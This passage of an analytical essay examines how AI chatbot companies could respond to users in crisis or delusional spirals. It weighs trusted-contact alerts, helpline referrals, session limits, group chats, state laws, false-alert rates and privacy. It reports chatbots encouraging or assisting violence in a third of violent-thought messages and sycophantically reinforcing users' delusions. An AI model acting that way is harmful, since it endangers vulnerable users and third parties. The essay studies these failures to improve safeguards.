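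Few users may know that the feature exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) reported that ChatGPT had never mentioned it to the reporter, her editor or several other users. A colleague who set up a new account saw nothing about it. When she asked, ChatGPT suggested that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice conversations. It also said that there had been "good adoption" but gave no figures.

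Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the alerts, and OpenAI does not seem to have extended them to delusions. To evaluate the alerts, outside researchers would need to know how many went out, how many contacts responded and what happened next. A company's own summary would be weaker evidence. Steven Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that makes them look good.

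### Helpline numbers

Chatbots more often respond to a crisis by giving the user a phone number. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases. Users expressed violent thoughts towards others in 82 messages. The chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of those cases and encouraged or assisted it in 33.3%.

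Many participants went through more than one crisis while messaging a chatbot. Moore and colleagues take this as a sign that giving out helpline numbers may not be effective. The evidence is limited because the chatbots often failed to offer any help, and the sample would tend to miss people whom a helpline had helped early on.

As an alternative, they suggest that crisis responders could review flagged conversations and join them. The user would not have to make a phone call, which some people in crisis find too hard. Nobody has tested this with people in delusional spirals, who might mistake the responder for another AI or fit them into the delusion.

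A chatbot can refer a user to a crisis line without anyone close to the user learning of the risk. Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at age 29, had confided for months in a ChatGPT persona called Harry, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT recommended the 988 line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. She also had a therapist, a close friend and parents who knew she was struggling, but none of them knew she was suicidal. Her case did not involve a delusion, but as with James, the people around her could not respond to something they had not heard.

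Even people who go looking for help often stop before they reach a person. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 3,800 people a month complete a self-test for suicidal thoughts on a Dutch helpline's website. About 70% score high for severity, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Chatbot users in a spiral would probably be even less likely to do so, since many of them don't think anything is wrong.

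### Suggestions to talk to a friend

The most detailed study of how people receive such suggestions is *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, which came out in November 2026. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues coded Reddit posts about chatbots and mental distress, then used the codes to write a survey. They gave it to 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. Just over half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

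Nearly everyone (89.1%) had received a referral to professional or crisis support, and almost all of them thought chatbots should give one. But more frequent referrals had no detectable association with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no association) or a trusted person (0.91). By contrast, people who more often received suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were more likely to say they had contacted someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, 95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49).

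This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the suggestions caused the contact. Someone with a supportive sister may mention her to the chatbot, which then suggests calling her. Participants also had to remember up to a year of conversations, and the survey had no questions about what they believed before and after talking to anyone.

The survey also helps explain why users resist. When asked why they had turned to a chatbot instead of a person, 62.4% said they did not want to burden or worry anyone, and 53.0% feared judgement or misunderstanding. About one in five feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that a hospital admission would leave nobody to look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease.

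A helpline number doesn't address these worries. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could instead help the user choose someone safe, write a short request for support or practise saying something difficult. If the user has a theory rather than a crisis, a similar feature could help them write a neutral question to someone qualified to judge the theory.

But more contact with people doesn't always challenge a false belief. ChatGPT urged Brooks to warn the authorities, and their silence only frightened him. A chatbot that tells users to contact people should also help them ask whether the idea is wrong.

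The best test would randomly assign some users to a chatbot that encourages human contact, then measure whom they spoke to and how certain they were of their beliefs afterwards. Nobody appears to have run such a trial with people in these feedback loops. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks while another played word games. After one week, the chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with others (1.95 versus 1.46), and a similar difference remained after two weeks. But the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. Suggestions to call a friend could likewise increase the wish for company without leading to any.

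A trial on the mental health app Koko is a better model for measuring contact. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock randomly assigned users whose posts suggested a crisis to receive or not receive an automated message designed to help them overcome barriers to seeking help. They measured whether people reported using crisis services, which is closer to contact than a click is. A chatbot company could copy this design and also ask users to rate how strongly they hold their beliefs.

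Following up with the user later may also help. Participants in *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) proposed, among other features, a chatbot that returns to an earlier concern, as a friend would, and asks whether the user went to get help. The user could lie, but the question would at least remind them of a plan they had dropped.

### Breaks and session limits

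OpenAI says that ChatGPT may suggest a break after extended use. This avoids most of the difficulty of detecting a delusion, because ChatGPT can show the reminder without judging what the user believes, but the user can close it and carry on.

A full break from AI assistants seems to increase human contact. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became slightly less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and reported more in-person interaction (by 0.18 standard deviations).

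Some participants asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot, though only 7.7% of the written comments explicitly mentioned this. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the break ended, among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

These results suggest that separation can produce some human contact by itself, so the two explanations for recovery are harder to tell apart than they seem. However, Zhao and colleagues did not measure false beliefs. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and all of them were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who thinks a chatbot is conscious and needs protection would probably refuse the offer.

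*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a French experiment that tested the opposite change. Researchers asked about half of 12,365 adults to have personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days. These people ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family than the comparison group did. Limiting long personal conversations might therefore give people some of that time back, although the experiment didn't test such a limit.

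In the averaging model, a session limit would work better for a user with a sceptical friend. Suppose the limit halves the chatbot's weight from 0.3 to 0.15. A user who gives the friend a weight of 0.06 would settle at a belief of 0.33 instead of 0.5. A user with no friend would still drift to complete certainty, but half as fast.

Limits at night might also protect users' sleep, even if their beliefs stayed the same. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 29 of the 185 accounts clearly described a loss of sleep. But if one chatbot closed at midnight, the user might switch to another company's.

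For this reason, *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that companion apps should help users turn to other people when a relationship with a chatbot ends. One design it proposes encourages the user to contact a friend they haven't talked to for a while. The paper doesn't show that users would follow this advice. If they did, a friend would be a better replacement for the chatbot than a cup of tea or a walk, at least for someone who needs reality testing. Even a new acquaintance may ease loneliness. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), first-year university students benefited more from texting with a stranger than with a chatbot.

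### Parents, group chats and other companies

OpenAI's parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's and receive an alert when the teenager shows signs of acute distress. These alerts could reach families who know nothing about the conversations, like the 13-year-old girl's parents, who found thousands of messages only after she became ill. But a teenager who is thrilled because they believe they have supernatural powers may not show these signs.

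Other companies have relied more on age limits and helplines. Character.AI, which hosts chatbots that play fictional characters, barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in November 2025. It had earlier introduced a weekly email telling parents how long their teenager spent on the app and with which characters, but not what the teenager wrote. Google notifies parents when a child with a supervised account first uses its chatbot Gemini. Anthropic, which restricts Claude to adults, announced in December 2025 that software would scan conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm and show a banner linking to helplines. None of these measures alerts a friend or relative when an adult may be delusional.

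A group chat could bring in a friend without the product having to detect a problem first. OpenAI introduced group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, which let several people talk to each other and to the chatbot in one conversation. A friend could read the chatbot's praise and disagree with it before the user could privately ask the chatbot for a rebuttal. Brooks had to carry messages between Gemini and ChatGPT to get a similar exchange.

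A group chat would help only if the user invited someone who might disagree. Users could fill the group with people who share the belief, as spiralists did with their forums, or return to a private chat afterwards. No published study seems to have tested whether a group chat makes a sycophantic chatbot more careful or lets it flatter several people at once.

### What the law requires

American state laws on companion chatbots concentrate on suicide and on reminding users that they are talking to a machine. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to crisis services. Operators must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human and repeat this at least every three hours in a continuing conversation.

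California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also, at least every three hours, suggest a break and repeat that it is not human.

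From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. The reports will show how often the message appeared, but not how many people contacted a service. Neither state's law requires a company to alert a friend or relative, or to respond to a delusion that involves no talk of suicide. Both laws cover chatbots that act as companions, so it is debatable how far they apply to someone who uses a general assistant to develop a theory of physics.

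The required reminders may not help users in a spiral. In University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius warns that telling isolated people their only source of support isn't human may make them feel more alone. The reminders may also fail to challenge a user's belief that the chatbot is conscious, since the user can agree that it isn't human and still believe this.

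China's internet regulator proposed stronger rules for human-like AI in a draft published for comment in December 2025. If a user explicitly threatened suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to notify the user's guardian or emergency contact. A pop-up would suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Companies would also have to identify extreme emotions and dependence, which might catch some spirals that the American laws would miss but could still overlook a calm user with a new theory of everything.

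### How many alerts would be wrong

Some critics want companies to act on signs of psychosis as well as suicide. An opinion piece in Undark (2025), for example, argues that a chatbot should stop mirroring the delusion and direct the user to human support when it detects such signs. Alerting a relative would be a more serious step, because a false alert could damage the user's reputation or relationships.

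The following calculation shows how often this might happen. It starts from OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose that software flags 90% of these people and 1% of everyone else, and that human reviewers then approve 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones. These rates are invented for illustration. The second column assumes that only 2% of users have named a contact and that these users are otherwise typical.

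| | All users | Users with a contact |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 900,000,000 | 18,000,000 |
| Users with signs of psychosis or mania | 630,000 | 12,600 |
| Correct flags | 567,000 | 11,340 |
| Wrong flags | 8,993,700 | 179,874 |
| Correct alerts after review | 510,300 | 10,206 |
| Wrong alerts after review | 449,685 | 8,994 |

Only about 6% of the flags are correct, even though the software is rarely wrong about any one user. Almost everyone is well, so even a 1% error rate produces far more wrong flags than correct ones. For half the flags to be correct without human review, the software could wrongly flag at most about one healthy user in 1,600.

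Human review raises the share of correct alerts to 53%, but if each review took ten minutes, checking every user's flags would require about 40,000 full-time reviewers. Limiting the system to users with a contact would cut this to about 800, but it would reach only 1.6% of the people who show signs of psychosis or mania.

Waiting for a second flag could help. If the software's errors in different weeks were independent, requiring flags in two consecutive weeks would remove 99% of the wrong flags before any human review, and 85% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the errors would not be independent. A novelist writing about a man who hears voices would probably trigger the software every week until the book was finished. Waiting would also delay help for someone whose condition is getting worse quickly.

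The disputed labels in Mehta and colleagues' study suggest that delusions are harder to recognise than explicit talk of suicide, so real software might do worse than these figures. A company could improve detection by assessing whole conversations instead of single messages, but role-play, religious belief and unusual scientific ideas would remain difficult to judge.

Suicide alerts face a related problem. A 2025 review reported by Scimex found that algorithms for identifying patients at high risk of suicide or self-harm predicted these outcomes poorly and produced many false positives. Trusted Contact should have an easier task, because it checks what users have already written rather than forecasting what they will do. An alert about a delusion would be closer to a diagnosis, and the reviewer would have to make it without meeting the person.

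### Privacy and the choice of contact

To detect delusions, a company would have to monitor conversations about religion, love and politics, and its staff would have to read some of them. Stanford's *When AI relationships trigger 'delusional spirals'* acknowledges that privacy concerns could hinder such detection. OpenAI addresses privacy in its suicide alerts by making them optional and withholding the transcripts. But if an alert about a delusion gave no details, the person who received it would be unable to discuss the belief.

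Users could decide in advance what a contact may learn. Someone with bipolar disorder might agree to let ChatGPT tell their sister if they stay up writing three nights in a row. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that people in her suicide support groups wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. This arrangement would suit people who already know they are at risk. But most of the Vanderbilt patients with psychosis linked to chatbot use were in their first episode, so many would have had little reason to sign up.

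A chosen contact can also be the wrong person to alert. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who used chatbots in a mental health crisis, found that the crisis often began with someone in their support network. One person had learned of a partner's infidelity, and another had just fought with their family. An alert to that partner could make matters worse, and if the partner were abusive, it could put the user in danger. The user can remove a contact in the settings, but may not think to do so during a crisis.

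A contact may share the user's belief. If Brooks had named one of the four friends who were excited about his theory, an alert would have reached someone who was encouraging him. A second contact would reduce this risk, but OpenAI currently allows only one. Users can also remove a sceptical contact once the chatbot has convinced them that nobody else understands.

Some people have no trusted contact to name. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 40.1% of participants said they turned to a chatbot because they had no one they trusted to talk to. For 16.3%, AI was their only support, and most of these people had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. A company could offer people without a contact a trained responder or a peer group such as the Human Line Project's, although the peer group would need far more moderators to accept referrals from a product with hundreds of millions of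 users.

Many users may also refuse such help. In a survey about how a chatbot should respond to someone who is thinking about suicide, 21.8% of participants ranked an immediate connection to a human first and 24.8% ranked it last. The preference for crisis resources or human help over continued conversation with the chatbot was weaker among people at higher risk. The survey asked about an imagined message, so people might choose differently in a real emergency.

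Alerts could be particularly risky for users who think someone is watching them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* found persecutory beliefs in 40 of the 185 accounts. If ChatGPT told one of these users that staff might read the conversation and contact a relative, it would confirm part of the fear. A secret alert would avoid this at first, but a user who found out about it would have better grounds for suspicion.

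A company might reduce the harm by explaining the alert system when the user signs up and letting the user see exactly what the contact received. The contact could also mention the alert at once and then talk about sleep or worry instead of the belief. No study has tested these precautions. Families who tried to force relatives out of high-control groups sometimes strengthened those relatives' belief that outsiders were persecuting them. For users who already feel watched, a company might do better to change the chatbot's replies than to send an alert.

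A company does not need to detect a problem automatically when a user asks for a person. After Brooks gave up his theory, he wrote to OpenAI's support team to report severe psychological harm and offered to share his transcripts. According to Adler, Brooks first received an automated screening message, and then the team explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. When Brooks wrote back to ask whether anyone had read his email, he received another generic reply.
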